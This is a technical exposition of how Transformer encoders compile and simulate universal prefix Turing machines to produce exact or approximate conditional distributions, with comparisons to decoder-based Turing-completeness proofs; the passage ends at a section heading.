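The program tape has no blanks to mark where the program ends, so the program is whatever the machine has read by the time it halts. No halting program can therefore be the beginning of another. If the machine halts after reading 101, it never reads a fourth bit, so 1011 cannot also be a program. Prefix machines are the standard choice for measuring how complicated a function is by the length of its shortest program.

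Simulating several tapes instead of one requires more variables at each position, including a head flag for each tape. Each tape also has its own attention heads. In each layer, the attention heads copy the current program bit, input symbol and work symbol to every position. The MLP looks up these three values and the state in the transition function, then updates the state, moves the tape heads, and writes on the work and output tapes where the rule calls for it. After the machine halts, two more layers turn the fractions on the output tapes into logits.

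### The program as a column of weights

The construction takes a resource bound $(R_t, R_s)$, which limits the machine to $R_t$ steps and to $R_s$ squares on any tape. The number of layers depends on $R_t$, and $R_s$ sets the number of extra tokens that the network puts in front of the input. The full sequence is

$$\text{START},\ p_1,\ p_2,\ \ldots,\ p_{R_s},\ \text{SEP},\ x_1,\ \ldots,\ x_{|x|},\ \text{END}.$$

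The $p_i$ are prompt tokens, which are the same for every input. They come from their own vocabulary, and each occurs exactly once. SEP separates them from the input. The prompt positions hold the program tape, the work tape and the output tapes. For instance, the vector at $p_5$ contains the fifth program bit and the fifth square of the work tape and of each output tape.

The program itself is in the embeddings of the prompt tokens. If the program is $z = z_1 z_2 \ldots z_{|z|}$, the embedding of $p_i$ is

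$$(b_i,\ w_1,\ w_2,\ \ldots,\ w_k), \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } i \le |z| \text{ and } z_i = 1,\\ -1 & \text{if } i \le |z| \text{ and } z_i = 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } i > |z|. \end{cases}$$

The numbers $w_1$ to $w_k$ are the same for all prompt tokens and all programs. Only the first column of the embedding table depends on the program, and each program bit takes up exactly one weight. The original ALTA compiler would have used two entries for a bit, one for 0 and one for 1. Shaw and colleagues changed it to use a single entry. A hidden unit that tests for a 1 gives this entry the weight +1, and a unit that tests for a 0 gives it −1.

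The value 0 for the unused squares is arbitrary. The machine halts after reading the last bit of $z$, so the attention head that reads the program tape never reaches the squares beyond it.

A toy prefix machine illustrates how this works. Suppose the machine reads one program bit, and if that bit is 0 it computes the parity of the input. If the bit is 1, it reads a second bit, gives that bit as its answer and halts without looking at the input. This machine has exactly three programs, and none of them is the beginning of another. With $R_s = 3$, the first column of the prompt embeddings is:

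| Program | Weight in $p_1$ | Weight in $p_2$ | Weight in $p_3$ | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | parity of the input |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | 0 | always 0 |
| 11 | +1 | +1 | 0 | always 1 |

For the input 1011, the sequence is START, $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$, SEP, 1, 0, 1, 1, END. Under program 0, the machine first reads the −1 in $p_1$ and enters *even*, then goes through the input as in the trace above. Under program 10, the machine reads +1 and then −1, outputs 0 and halts. The two networks have the same attention and MLP weights and differ in two numbers.

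A universal prefix machine has a longer list of rules, but the encoder simulates it in the same way. Because the machine is universal, it has a program $z$ for every computable function from inputs to rational logits. If $z$ runs within the resource bound $R$ on every input, the encoder with $z$ in its prompt embeddings computes the function exactly, subject to the conditions below. Shaw and colleagues call the procedure that produces the weights $\text{zmap}(T, R, z)$, where $T$ is the universal machine. They implemented it in Python with ALTA and checked it with unit tests.

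Qiu and colleagues' decoder also runs programs from a prompt, but its programs are ordinary text in a fixed vocabulary, so the network stays the same when the program changes. In the encoder, the program is part of the weights. The encoder also gets larger as $R_s$ increases, because each additional square needs a prompt token with its own embedding.

### Storing the program in the MLP

Shaw and colleagues also outline an encoder that stores the program in the MLP instead of the prompt. The tokens in front of the input are then padding, and the network first writes the program onto them. The MLP has a rule for each program bit, such as "if the counter is at 5, write a 1". Each layer writes one bit at the position with the head flag, moves the flag one place to the right and increases the counter by one. Once the program is in place, the simulation runs as before. This version needs additional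 layers to load the program, and its MLP has to grow with the program, whereas the prompt version uses an MLP of the same size for every program.

Musat stores the program in the MLP too, but in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. One block of the MLP's first weight matrix is a square table $W$, whose entries are all either 0 or a small number $\delta$. Two one-hot pointers in the residual stream, $r$ for the row and $c$ for the column, select a single entry. If the column pointer is at $j$, hidden unit $i$ computes

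$$\max(0,\ W_{ij} + \delta r_i - \delta).$$

In the selected row $r_i = 1$, and the result is $W_{ij}$. In every other row $r_i = 0$, and the result is 0, because $W_{ij}$ is never larger than $\delta$. Each pass through the loop reads one entry, writes it as a bit on the newest position at the right end of the context, and advances the pointers. During the loop, the simulated machine stays in a waiting state. After the last entry, a flag switches the machine to its real initial state, and the machine decodes and runs the program.

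### What the construction assumes

All layers have the same weights, because a Turing machine applies the same transition function at every step. The construction also fits a Transformer with separate weights for each layer, since those weights can be identical. It needs no absolute position embeddings. The neighbour heads use only the distances −1 and +1, and the prompt tokens appear in a fixed order, so every program bit ends up on its own square. The weights take only a few different values, such as −1, 0 and 1, however long the input is, whereas the palindrome network of the previous section needed position numbers that take more bits as the input grows.

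The imitation is exact only in the limit of hard attention, as the scale goes to infinity, because at any fixed scale the total error grows with the number of positions. With the default scale of 100, each wrong position has a softmax weight of about $e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$, so with 1,000 positions the total error in reading a symbol is about $4 \times 10^{-41}$. This error disappears in 32-bit arithmetic when the network adds it to 1, and it would reach 1% only with more than $10^{41}$ positions. Musat avoids this error by defining the network with hard attention.

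The third condition departs further from practice. Standard Transformers apply layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to the spread of its entries, and ALTA's compiled networks leave it out. The compiled rules rely on a 1 being exactly 1, but normalisation would shift and rescale the entries by amounts that depend on the rest of the vector. To read out the logits, the prefix-machine version keeps running counts in some entries, which can become arbitrarily large. If a vector of 20 entries contains a count of 1,000 and the rest are flags, normalisation shrinks the difference between a flag of 0 and a flag of 1 to about 0.005, and a rule with a fixed bias could no longer tell them apart.

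Shaw and colleagues ran into this problem in their parity experiments, which required 42-layer networks that they couldn't train without some kind of normalisation. They used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1, and adapted the compiler to it. They represented each variable as a row of −1s with a single 1, and scaled up the weights so that each layer's outputs lay well into the flat parts of the tanh curve, where small disturbances make no difference. This works for variables with a fixed list of values, the only kind in the parity program. It does not carry over directly to the running counts of the full construction, because tanh would turn counts of 10 and 1,000 into practically the same number.

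## How the encoder's computation becomes a conditional distribution

When the simulated machine halts, its output tapes hold one string of symbols for each label, but the softmax takes one number for each label. Shaw and colleagues chose a tape format that the encoder can convert to numbers with operations it already has, by adding up 1s in the MLP and taking an average in an attention head.

### The representation result

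The inputs come from a countable set $\mathcal{X}$, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The set of all finite strings over a finite alphabet is countable, and so is the set of all digital images, but the set of real numbers is not. The set of labels $\mathcal{Y}$ is finite, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all computable model functions, each of which maps every input to $|\mathcal{Y}|$ rational logits.

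Let $T$ be a universal prefix machine that receives $x$ as a string of tokens on its input tape and writes logits in the format described below. Let $f_T^z$ be the model function that $T$ computes with program $z$. For a resource bound $R = (R_t, R_s)$, let $\mathcal{Z}_{T,R}$ be the set of programs with which $T$ halts within the bound, with valid logits on its output tapes, for every input in $\mathcal{X}$. The result is

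$$\forall T\ \ \forall R\ \ \forall z \in \mathcal{Z}_{T,R}\ \ \forall x \in \mathcal{X}:\quad m_R\big(\text{zmap}(T,R,z)\big)(x) = f_T^z(x).$$

Here $\text{zmap}(T,R,z)$ is the compiled set of weights. The function $m_R$ puts the $R_s$ prompt tokens in front of the input, runs the network with these weights and returns the logits. The weights may depend on the machine, the bound and the program, but not on the input.

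The network reproduces the program's logits, which is stronger than reproducing its probabilities. For example, logits of 3/4 and 0 give the same distribution as logits of 0 and −3/4, but they belong to different model functions.

Because $T$ is universal, a result about all its programs becomes a result about all computable model functions. The bound $R$ complicates this step. A machine that halts within $R_t$ steps can't read more than about $R_t$ input symbols. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains binary strings of every length, a parity program exceeds any bound on long enough strings, so it is not in $\mathcal{Z}_{T,R}$ for any $R$. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains only strings of up to $n$ symbols, it is finite, and some bound is large enough for all of it. For computable model functions in general, the result therefore has the order

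$$\forall f \in \mathcal{F}\ \ \forall n\ \ \exists R\ \ \exists z\ \ \forall x \text{ with } |x| \le n:\quad m_R\big(\text{zmap}(T,R,z)\big)(x) = f(x).$$

This is the weaker order that Qiao and colleagues found in most published theorems on Turing-completeness, in which the network may grow as the length limit rises. Shaw and colleagues write that a Transformer with finitely many layers and a finite context cannot be strictly universal, and they claim universality only in the limit as the number of layers and the context length increase.

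### Writing a logit as a fraction

The machine has one output tape for each label. It writes on each tape from left to right and never goes back. To write the logit $n/d$ or $-n/d$, it produces

$$s,\ \underbrace{1, 1, \ldots, 1}_{n},\ 0,\ \underbrace{1, 1, \ldots, 1}_{d-1}$$

and leaves the rest of the tape blank. The symbol $s$ gives the sign. The numerator and denominator appear as tally marks, with a 0 to separate them. Taking $s = 1$ for a positive sign, some examples are:

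| Logit | Tape | Number of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1 111 0 111 | 8 |
| −3/4 | 0 111 0 111 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 11 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 0 | 2 |

A logit written as $n/d$ takes $n + d + 1$ symbols. The machine could also write 3/4 as 6/8, which takes 15 symbols.

Tally marks are an inefficient way to write numbers. A logit of 1.4, or 7/5, takes 13 symbols, whereas 1.386, or 693/500, takes 1,194. With a second logit of 0, this only changes the probability from 0.8022 to 0.79995. Shaw and colleagues chose the format to simplify the construction, and they point out that the choice of format changes the length of the shortest program for a function by at most a constant. This is not true of running time, because the machine writes at most one symbol per tape in each step and each step takes a layer. Writing out the second fraction therefore takes more than a thousand layers.

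### Counting and averaging

The encoder does not store the symbols on an output tape, as it does for the work tape. Instead it keeps three variables for each output tape and updates them whenever the machine writes a symbol there:

- The variable *sign* records the first symbol.
- The variable *sum* is a number that starts at 0. Each 1 in the numerator adds 1 to it at the START position, or subtracts 1 if the sign is negative. At every other position it stays at 0.
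- The variable *key* is a flag that starts at 1 at START and at 0 elsewhere. Each 1 after the separating 0 sets the flag to 1 at one more position.

For the logit 3/4, the variables change as follows.

| Symbol written | Sum at START | Positions with *key* = 1 | Average sum over these positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sign) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
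| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3/4 |

Once the machine has halted, an attention head computes the logit by averaging *sum* over every position where *key* is 1. START contributes 3 and the other three positions contribute 0, so the logit is (3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3/4, regardless of which three positions these are.

START always has the flag, so the tape carries only $d - 1$ marks for the denominator and the head always has at least one position to average over. In ALTA, a head that selects no position has an undefined output, which here would correspond to a denominator of zero.

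The network uses attention for this step because the step requires division. An MLP with ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, and $n/d$ is not one. Attention can divide because its weights must sum to 1, so four positions with equal scores each get a weight of 1/4.

This only works with hard attention that shares its weight among tied positions. Some other proofs use unique hard attention, which selects a single position and would return either 3 or 0 on the tape above. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) note in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that unique hard attention has no direct connection to softmax attention.

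Suppose the second label has a logit of 0. Its tape holds only the sign and the separating 0, so *sum* is 0, START is the only flagged position, and the average is 0/1 = 0. The softmax then gives

$$p(y_1 \mid x) = \frac{e^{3/4}}{e^{3/4} + e^0} \approx \frac{2.117}{3.117} \approx 0.679, \qquad p(y_2 \mid x) \approx 0.321.$$

For example, a program could work out the parity of the input, then write 3/4 on the tape of the correct label and 0 on the other. The compiled encoder would give the correct parity a probability of 0.679 on every string within its bound. If the program wrote 10 instead of 3/4, which takes 12 symbols, the probability would be 0.99995. The machine can write on all its output tapes in the same step, so the longest tape determines the number of steps. The averaging and readout add two layers, which brings the depth to $R_t + 2$.

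Each output tape requires three attention heads, and the program, input and work tapes together require seven. A network with two labels therefore has 13 heads in every layer, and one with 100 labels has 307. These numbers do not depend on the resource bound.

### What the compiler had to learn to do

The original version of ALTA could not have produced this network. Shaw and colleagues designed it for deterministic algorithms and stated that it did not support probabilistic output distributions. A program had one output variable with a fixed list of values, and the network applied the softmax to that variable's one-hot code. With two labels, the logits were always 1 and 0 in some order, so the probabilities were always 0.731 and 0.269. These fixed probabilities did not affect the result because the network used only the label with the highest score.

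For the 2025 paper, Shaw and colleagues allowed several output variables, so that the network's last step can pick out one averaged number for each label. They also changed how the compiler treats numerical variables such as *sum*. Originally, the programmer had to list the allowed values in advance, and the MLP rounded each number to the nearest one. If the list included every value that *sum* might take, the MLP would have to grow with the numerators.

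The new version has no such list. Because of the residual connection, an MLP rule can add a fixed amount to a numerical variable whatever its current value, so two rules, one for +1 and one for −1, are enough for numerators of any size. Rules can no longer test the value of a numerical variable, but the construction never needs them to, since the machine's state records whether it is writing the numerator or the denominator.

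### How exact the logits are

Softmax attention makes a small error when it averages, just as it does when it reads a symbol. Suppose flagged positions have a score of $\lambda$, the scale factor, and $m$ other positions have a score of 0. If everything before this step is exact, softmax attention returns

$$\frac{3}{4 + m\,e^{-\lambda}}$$

instead of 3/4. At ALTA's default scale the difference is again negligible. With $\lambda = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the result would be 0.742, and the probability of the first label would be 0.677 instead of 0.679.

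This network outputs the scores themselves, so any error that survives rounding changes the probabilities. If it output only the highest-scoring label, errors of this size would usually not matter, because they would not change which label scores highest. The scale factor needed to control the error grows only logarithmically with the context length, because the gap between the scores of flagged and unflagged positions is always $\lambda$. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that in some earlier constructions the gap shrinks as the sequence gets longer, so the scale factor has to grow polynomially.

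### What Shaw and colleagues proved and what they tested

The representation result appears in the appendix as a condition that the compiled weights satisfy, not as a numbered theorem. The paper's numbered theorems, which concern the length of descriptions of data, build on this condition. Shaw and colleagues prove the step from the condition to those theorems in full.

They support the condition with a construction and tests of their code. They print the complete ALTA program for a single-tape machine and describe in words how to extend it to several tapes and how to decode the logits. They omit the full multi-tape program for brevity but report that they verified it with unit tests. The condition covers infinitely many machines, programs and inputs, so no finite set of tests can prove it.

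However, a general argument by induction is easy to give. Before the first layer, the variables match the machine's starting configuration. If they match the configuration after $k$ steps, the next layer applies the machine's transition function, so they also match after $k + 1$ steps. They therefore match when the machine halts, and *sum* and *key* then hold the numerator and the denominator. This makes a mistake more likely in the code than in the idea. Unit tests are good at finding coding mistakes, but only in the cases they cover.

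Brösamle and Eckstein wrote out the proofs for their own construction, which simulates Turing machines using decoders that generate intermediate steps. They also compiled Turing machines into working networks and checked these on randomly generated machines.

### Why the logits are rational

A Turing machine can't finish writing the decimal digits of $\sqrt{2}$, so a definition of computability for functions with real-valued logits has to use approximations. Shaw and colleagues give the usual definition, in which the program receives a whole number $a$ along with the input and must return a fraction within $1/a$ of the true value. For $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41421$, it could return 7/5 when $a$ is 10 and 17/12 when $a$ is 100.

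Shaw and colleagues chose not to build their theory on this definition because they thought it would add much complexity for little practical benefit. The definition also fits an encoder awkwardly, because an encoder gives one answer for each input. $a$ would have to become part of the input, and the network would compute a series of approximations instead of one distribution. Shaw and colleagues add that rational-valued functions can approximate any real-valued function as closely as one likes.

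Their other reason is that real networks have finite precision, so the floating-point logits are all whole numbers or fractions whose denominator is a power of two. Such fractions can be very long in the tally format, though. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13,421,773/134,217,728, which would take 147,639,502 symbols to write on an output tape, compared with 12 for 1/10. Binary numerals would be far shorter, but the averaging head needs one flagged position for each unit of the denominator, so the network would have to divide in some other way.

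### How the result differs from earlier ones

Most earlier proofs that Transformers can simulate Turing machines concern other architectures and outputs without probabilities. According to Shaw and colleagues, this work began with an encoder-decoder Transformer that decides whether a string belongs to a language. Later proofs covered decoders alone, and another covered a decoder connected to an external memory tape. All of these networks write something out before they finish computing, whereas the encoder does all its computing in its layers.

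Shaw and colleagues regard a result about probabilities in decoders with intermediate steps as the closest to their own. That result does not extend directly to prefix machines, which their theory requires. The two results also differ in where randomness enters. A decoder that samples its intermediate tokens makes random choices during the computation, so different runs can take different paths. The encoder imitates a deterministic machine that calculates the logits, and randomness enters only if someone samples a label from the resulting distribution.

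## Which conditional distributions an encoder can and cannot represent

Shaw and colleagues' result concerns logits, but people usually describe a distribution by its probabilities, such as 2/3 for one label and 1/3 for another. The softmax converts logits to probabilities, and some very simple distributions have no rational logits. Others have rational logits that no program can compute.

Below, a distribution is *exact* if a single program outputs its logits, so that for every limit on input length, some compiled encoder running that program gives exactly the right probabilities. It is *approximable* if, for every tolerance, some program gives probabilities within that tolerance of the right ones, and *excluded* if there is some tolerance that no program can meet.

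### Rational logits and rational probabilities

Suppose two labels have the logits $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. The softmax denominators cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\ell_1 - \ell_2}.$$

The ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference of their logits. If the logits are rational and different, this ratio is irrational, because $e$ raised to any nonzero rational number is irrational. Two rational probabilities have a rational ratio, so their logits must be equal, which makes the probabilities equal. The same argument applies to every pair in a larger label set, so with rational logits, the uniform distribution is the only one with all-rational probabilities that the encoder can represent exactly.

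Even one rational probability is too many. Suppose label 1 has the rational probability $r$. Multiplying out the softmax gives

$$(1-r)\,e^{\ell_1} - r\sum_{j \ne 1} e^{\ell_j} = 0 .$$

Lindemann and Weierstrass proved in the 1880s that a sum of exponentials of different rational numbers, with rational coefficients, is 0 only if every coefficient is 0. If an encoder has rational logits and gives label 1 a rational probability $p$, then $(1-p)e^{\ell_1} - p\sum_{j \neq 1} e^{\ell_j} = 0$. A label whose logit differs from $\ell_1$ would contribute a negative coefficient that nothing could cancel, so all the logits are equal. An encoder with three labels therefore can't give one of them a probability of exactly 1/2.

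The encoder has no trouble with the number 2/3 itself. Its averaging head produces 2/3 exactly from a tape of six symbols, but the softmax then turns this logit into a probability of 0.661. For a split of 2/3 to 1/3, with the second logit at 0, the first has to be $\ln 2 = 0.693147\ldots$, which is irrational. Some fractions near it are:

| Logit | Symbols on the output tape | Distance from ln 2 | Probability of the first label |
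|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 6 | 0.026481 | 0.660756 |
| 9/13 | 23 | 0.000839 | 0.666480 |
| 61/88 | 150 | 0.000035 | 0.666674 |
| 6931/10000 | 16,932 | 0.000047 | 0.666656 |

The decimal 0.6931 is about 18 times closer to $\ln 2$ than 9/13 is, but the encoder needs a layer for every symbol it writes, so this decimal would take almost 17,000 layers. The fraction 61/88 is closer still and takes less than a hundredth of the tape that 0.6931 does. Every irrational number has infinitely many fractions $n/d$ within $1/d^2$ of it, whereas a decimal cut off after a few digits, written as a fraction whose denominator $d$ is a power of ten, usually has an error not far below $1/d$.

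In practice, a logit of 9/13 would be close enough. If the labels followed the 2/3 to 1/3 split, a forecaster using the resulting probability of 0.66648 would incur only about one extra bit of log loss for every nine million labels. More generally, if every logit is within $\varepsilon$ of its target, each probability is within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of its target, because the softmax's numerator and denominator can each be off by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Logit errors of 0.01 change each probability by at most about 2% of its value.

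The conditional distributions an encoder can represent exactly are those with positive probabilities in which every log-ratio $\log\big(p(y \mid x)/p(y' \mid x)\big)$ is a rational number that a program can compute as a fraction. The encoder can then give one label a logit of 0 and give each other label the logarithm of its probability ratio to that label.

### Zero probabilities

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so no label gets a probability of exactly 0, and with two or more labels none gets exactly 1. An encoder can therefore only approximate the distribution for a task with one definite right answer, although its highest-scoring label can still be right every time.

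A short tape is enough to bring a probability close to zero. With two labels, a logit of 14 for the correct label and 0 for the other gives the wrong label a probability of 0.00000083, and the tape holds 16 symbols. A logit of 21 takes 23 symbols, the same number as 9/13 takes, and lowers that probability to less than one in a billion. Each additional 1 on the tape divides the wrong label's probability by about 2.7.

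The softmax, not attention or the MLP, prevents an encoder from giving any label a probability of exactly zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) analyses *sparsemax*, an alternative output function that gives low-scoring labels exactly zero probability.

On real hardware, even the softmax can produce zeros because of underflow, which rounds a number to zero when it is at least as close to zero as to any other number in the format. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens to $e^{-104}$, so a label whose logit is 104 below the highest is stored with probability 0. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) deliberately uses underflow in translating logical formulas into Transformers. Rounding also makes every stored probability rational, so the irrational probabilities of the previous section don't occur on a real machine either. Both limits still apply to the exact softmax,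 which is the function in the theorem.

### Real-valued logits

$\ln 2$ is irrational, but it is computable in the sense that the previous section gave for real-valued functions. A function $f$ is computable in this sense if some program $g$, given an input $x$ and an accuracy $a$, returns a fraction $g(x,a)$ within $1/a$ of $f(x)$. With several labels, each logit must satisfy this condition.

Laplace's rule of succession is an example. After a string of $n$ symbols of which $k$ are 1s, the rule gives the next symbol a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being a 1. After the one-symbol string 1, this is 2/3. All of these probabilities are rational and easy to calculate, but the logit of 1 against 0 is

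$$\ln\frac{k+1}{n-k+1},$$

which is rational only when the string has as many 1s as 0s. On every other string the encoder can only come close.

One can approximate such a function by fixing $a$ and building it into the program. The function $g(\cdot, a)$ has rational values, so the theorem applies to it, and its error is at most $1/a$ on every input. A larger $a$ requires a different program and usually more layers, since longer fractions take more steps to write. As $a$ grows, the encoders converge to the true function, but none of them equals it if any of its logits is irrational.

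### Distributions that no program computes

Suppose the inputs are descriptions of Turing machines and the labels are "halts" and "runs forever". The logit of "halts" is 1 if the machine halts on a blank tape and 0 if it doesn't, and the other logit is always 0. The probability of "halts" is then 0.731 for machines that halt and 0.5 for the rest. A program that computed these logits, even to within 1/4, would solve the halting problem, because one could check whether its logit for "halts" was above 1/2. No program can do that, so an encoder cannot represent this distribution.

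A distribution can depend on whether a machine halts and still be approximable. If the machine halts after exactly $t$ steps, let the logit of "halts" be $2^{-t}$, and if it never halts, let the logit be 0. To approximate the logit within $1/a$, a program runs the machine for $k$ steps, where $2^k \ge a$. If the machine has halted by then, the program returns $2^{-t}$. Otherwise it returns 0, which is off by less than $2^{-k}$. Every logit is rational, but no program can compute them all exactly, because checking whether the exact logit is above 0 would decide whether the machine halts. For the same reason, the approximations aren't always enough to determine which label is more likely.

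If the inputs have at most $n$ symbols, an encoder can represent even the halting distribution, because there are finitely many inputs and a program can contain a table of the answers. A much shorter program contains only the number of machines with descriptions of up to $n$ symbols that halt. It runs all these machines in parallel until that many have halted, then labels the others "runs forever". Its length grows linearly with $n$, but its running time, and with it the number of layers, grows faster than any computable function. Both methods need a new program for each $n$, and no algorithm can produce these programs from $n$.

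For a computable $f$ with rational logits, one can choose the program before the length limit:

$$\forall f \in \mathcal{F}\ \ \exists z\ \ \forall n\ \ \exists R\ \ \forall x \text{ with } |x| \le n:\quad m_R\big(\text{zmap}(T,R,z)\big)(x) = f(x).$$

This is stronger than the order in the previous section, where the program could change with $n$. Here the program, which describes $f$, stays the same, and only the resource bound has to grow.

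The exclusion also depends on the weights. A Transformer with Chaitin's constant as a weight recognises an uncomputable language, as an earlier section showed, but the compiled weights come from a small set of values and cannot encode such a number. Even with unlimited precision, a network of fixed size has limits. Dooley and colleagues consider symmetric functions, which depend only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols, the number of possible combinations of counts in a string of length $n$ grows like $n^5$, and a symmetric function can assign an answer to each combination independently. Since the VC dimension of a fixed-size Transformer grows no faster than $n^4$, it cannot compute some of these functions on long enough strings, even if its weights are arbitrary real numbers that change with $n$. This counting argument does not identify a particular function, and the functions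 it shows to exist may be uncomputable.

### Strings of every length

A machine that halts within $R_t$ steps reads only about the first $R_t$ input symbols, so it produces the same logits for any two strings that agree on those symbols.

Each member of the compiled family reads only a bounded prefix of its input, so none computes parity at every length. If a string is longer than a member can read, flipping the string's last bit changes the parity but not the output distribution, so the correct answer has probability 1/2 or less on at least one of the two strings. For the same reason, no member can determine at every length whether a string contains a 1 or what its last symbol is. The only questions a member can answer at every length are those settled by a bounded prefix, such as whether the string starts with 101.

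A larger $R_t$ moves the limit but doesn't remove it. An encoder with too few layers for its input would reach the readout with blank output tapes. Its variables would still have their starting values, which decode to a logit of 0 for every label, so if the last two layers read them anyway, every label would get the same probability. The handmade parity network in Shaw and colleagues' experiments has a similar limit. It processes one bit per layer, and it has 42 layers because the test strings have up to 40 symbols.

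This limit comes from the simulated tape head. Attention can reach any position in one step, so an encoder built directly for the last-symbol question needs only one attention head, which copies the symbol to the left of END. Parity is harder, but *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a single four-layer Transformer that computes it at every length. The network uses softmax attention without layer normalisation, and it works with or without causal masking. Its position encodings depend only on the position and grow at most polynomially, but numbers that keep growing would eventually exceed any fixed precision.

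Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer is never enough to compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of positions at which flipping a bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. Parity has average sensitivity $n$, because every flip changes the answer. In a one-layer network, only the attention at the last position affects the output, and once the last bit is fixed, each head's result there is a ratio of linear functions of the other bits. They used this to show that the network's average sensitivity is at most about $\sqrt{n}$, up to a power of $\log n$. Two layers suffice with less practical ingredients, such as position encodings that depend on the input length.

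### Next-token prediction

The theorem covers next-token prediction because the label set is the model's vocabulary, which is finite. Real models also have a finite context window, so some resource bound is large enough for all their inputs. The results above therefore apply to them, and no token has probability zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that softmax language models consequently give some probability even to token sequences that their own tokenizer would never produce. Distributions over whole strings have infinitely many outcomes and need a separate argument.

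The construction is impractical for a vocabulary of ordinary size. The number of attention heads grows with the number of labels, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens requires 147,463 heads in every layer. The residual stream vectors also get longer in proportion to the vocabulary size.

Real language models use much shorter vectors than the theorem does, which limits the distributions they can represent. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, trained models with the same vocabulary and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get the logits, so the logits for all possible texts lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions out of 49,152. If the true distributions need more dimensions, the model can't match them all, however good its earlier layers are. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

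For example, in a model with one-dimensional vectors and three tokens, the logits for any text are a multiple of the same three output weights. If one text requires logits of (1, 0, 0) and another requires (0, 1, 0), no choice of weights gives both, even after adding a constant to all three logits. The compiled encoder avoids this problem because it calculates each token's logit separately.

The bottleneck is less severe if only the most likely token matters. Godey and Artzi proved that vectors of length 2 are enough to give the top token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the tokens' output weights are evenly spaced points on a circle, a vector that points towards one token gives that token the highest logit. As the vector grows from zero, the token's probability rises continuously from an equal share towards 1, so some length gives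 the right value. The weights and the vector also determine the other tokens' probabilities, so the model can't set them independently.

### Cases

| Distribution | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all labels | Exact | All logits are equal |
| 0.679 for the correct parity | Exact | The logits are 3/4 and 0 |
| 2/3 for one label and 1/3 for the other | Approximable | The logit would have to be ln 2 |
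| Rule of succession | Approximable | Most of its logits are irrational |
| Probability 1 for the correct parity | Approximable | The softmax never gives 0 |
| Logit $2^{-t}$ if a machine halts after $t$ steps, otherwise 0 | Approximable | Exact logits would solve the halting problem |
| Logit 1 if a machine halts, otherwise 0 | Excluded | Even rough logits would solve the halting problem |
| Parity at every length, with one compiled encoder | Excluded | The machine reads only about $R_t$ symbols |
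| Next token, with computable rational logits | Exact | The vocabulary is a finite label set |

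## How decoders run Turing machines by writing out their steps

Shaw and colleagues' encoder uses one layer for each step of the machine it imitates, so a longer run needs a deeper network. A decoder can instead generate one token for each step, which keeps the number of layers fixed while the record of the run accumulates in the context. This approach came first. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) used it to give the first proof that Transformers can run any Turing machine, and *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) is a revised version.

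### One output for each step

The network has an encoder and a decoder, like the original Transformer. The encoder has one layer, which only lets the decoder look up input symbols by position. The decoder has three layers and produces one output vector for each step of the machine. The vector for step $i$ contains the machine's state, the symbol under the tape head and the direction of the previous move. Only finitely many such vectors exist, so each counts as a token from a finite vocabulary.

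None of these vectors contains the tape, so the decoder computes the contents of a square from the record of earlier steps when it needs them.

To produce the vector for step $i+1$, the decoder needs the machine's next state and the symbol on the square where the tape head will be. The first layer's MLP applies the transition function to every vector so far, which gives for each step $j$ the next state, the symbol $v_j$ that the machine wrote, and its move $m_j$, which is +1 for right and −1 for left. The output vectors can leave out the written symbol because this layer can recompute it from the state and the symbol read.

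The second layer locates the tape head. If the tape head starts on square 0, its square at step $i+1$ is the sum of all the moves so far:

$$c_{i+1} = m_0 + m_1 + \dots + m_i .$$

Attention can't add, but an attention head that gives every past step the same score returns the average move, which is $c_{i+1}/(i+1)$.

The third layer finds the most recent step at which the tape head was on square $c_{i+1}$ and copies the symbol that the machine wrote then. The position embeddings contain $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$, and with their help the layer gives step $j$ the score $-|\chi_{ij}|$, where

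$$\chi_{ij} = \varepsilon_i\,\varepsilon_j\Big(c_{i+1} - c_j + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\varepsilon_i\,\varepsilon_j\Big), \qquad \varepsilon_k = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If the tape head was on a different square at step $j$ than at step $i+1$, then $|c_{i+1} - c_j| \ge 1$ and $|\chi_{ij}|$ is at least $\tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon_i^2$. If it was on the same square, only the small last term remains, and $|\chi_{ij}|$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon_i^2$. Every visit to that square therefore scores higher than any step spent elsewhere. Among several visits, the latest scores highest because the last term shrinks as $j$ grows.

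If the tape head has never been on the square, the latest step, $i$, gets the highest score. The head moves at every step, so it can't have been on that square at step $i$, and the network treats this result as a blank square. While the machine is still reading its input for the first time, the decoder copies the symbols from the encoder.

### A run of four steps

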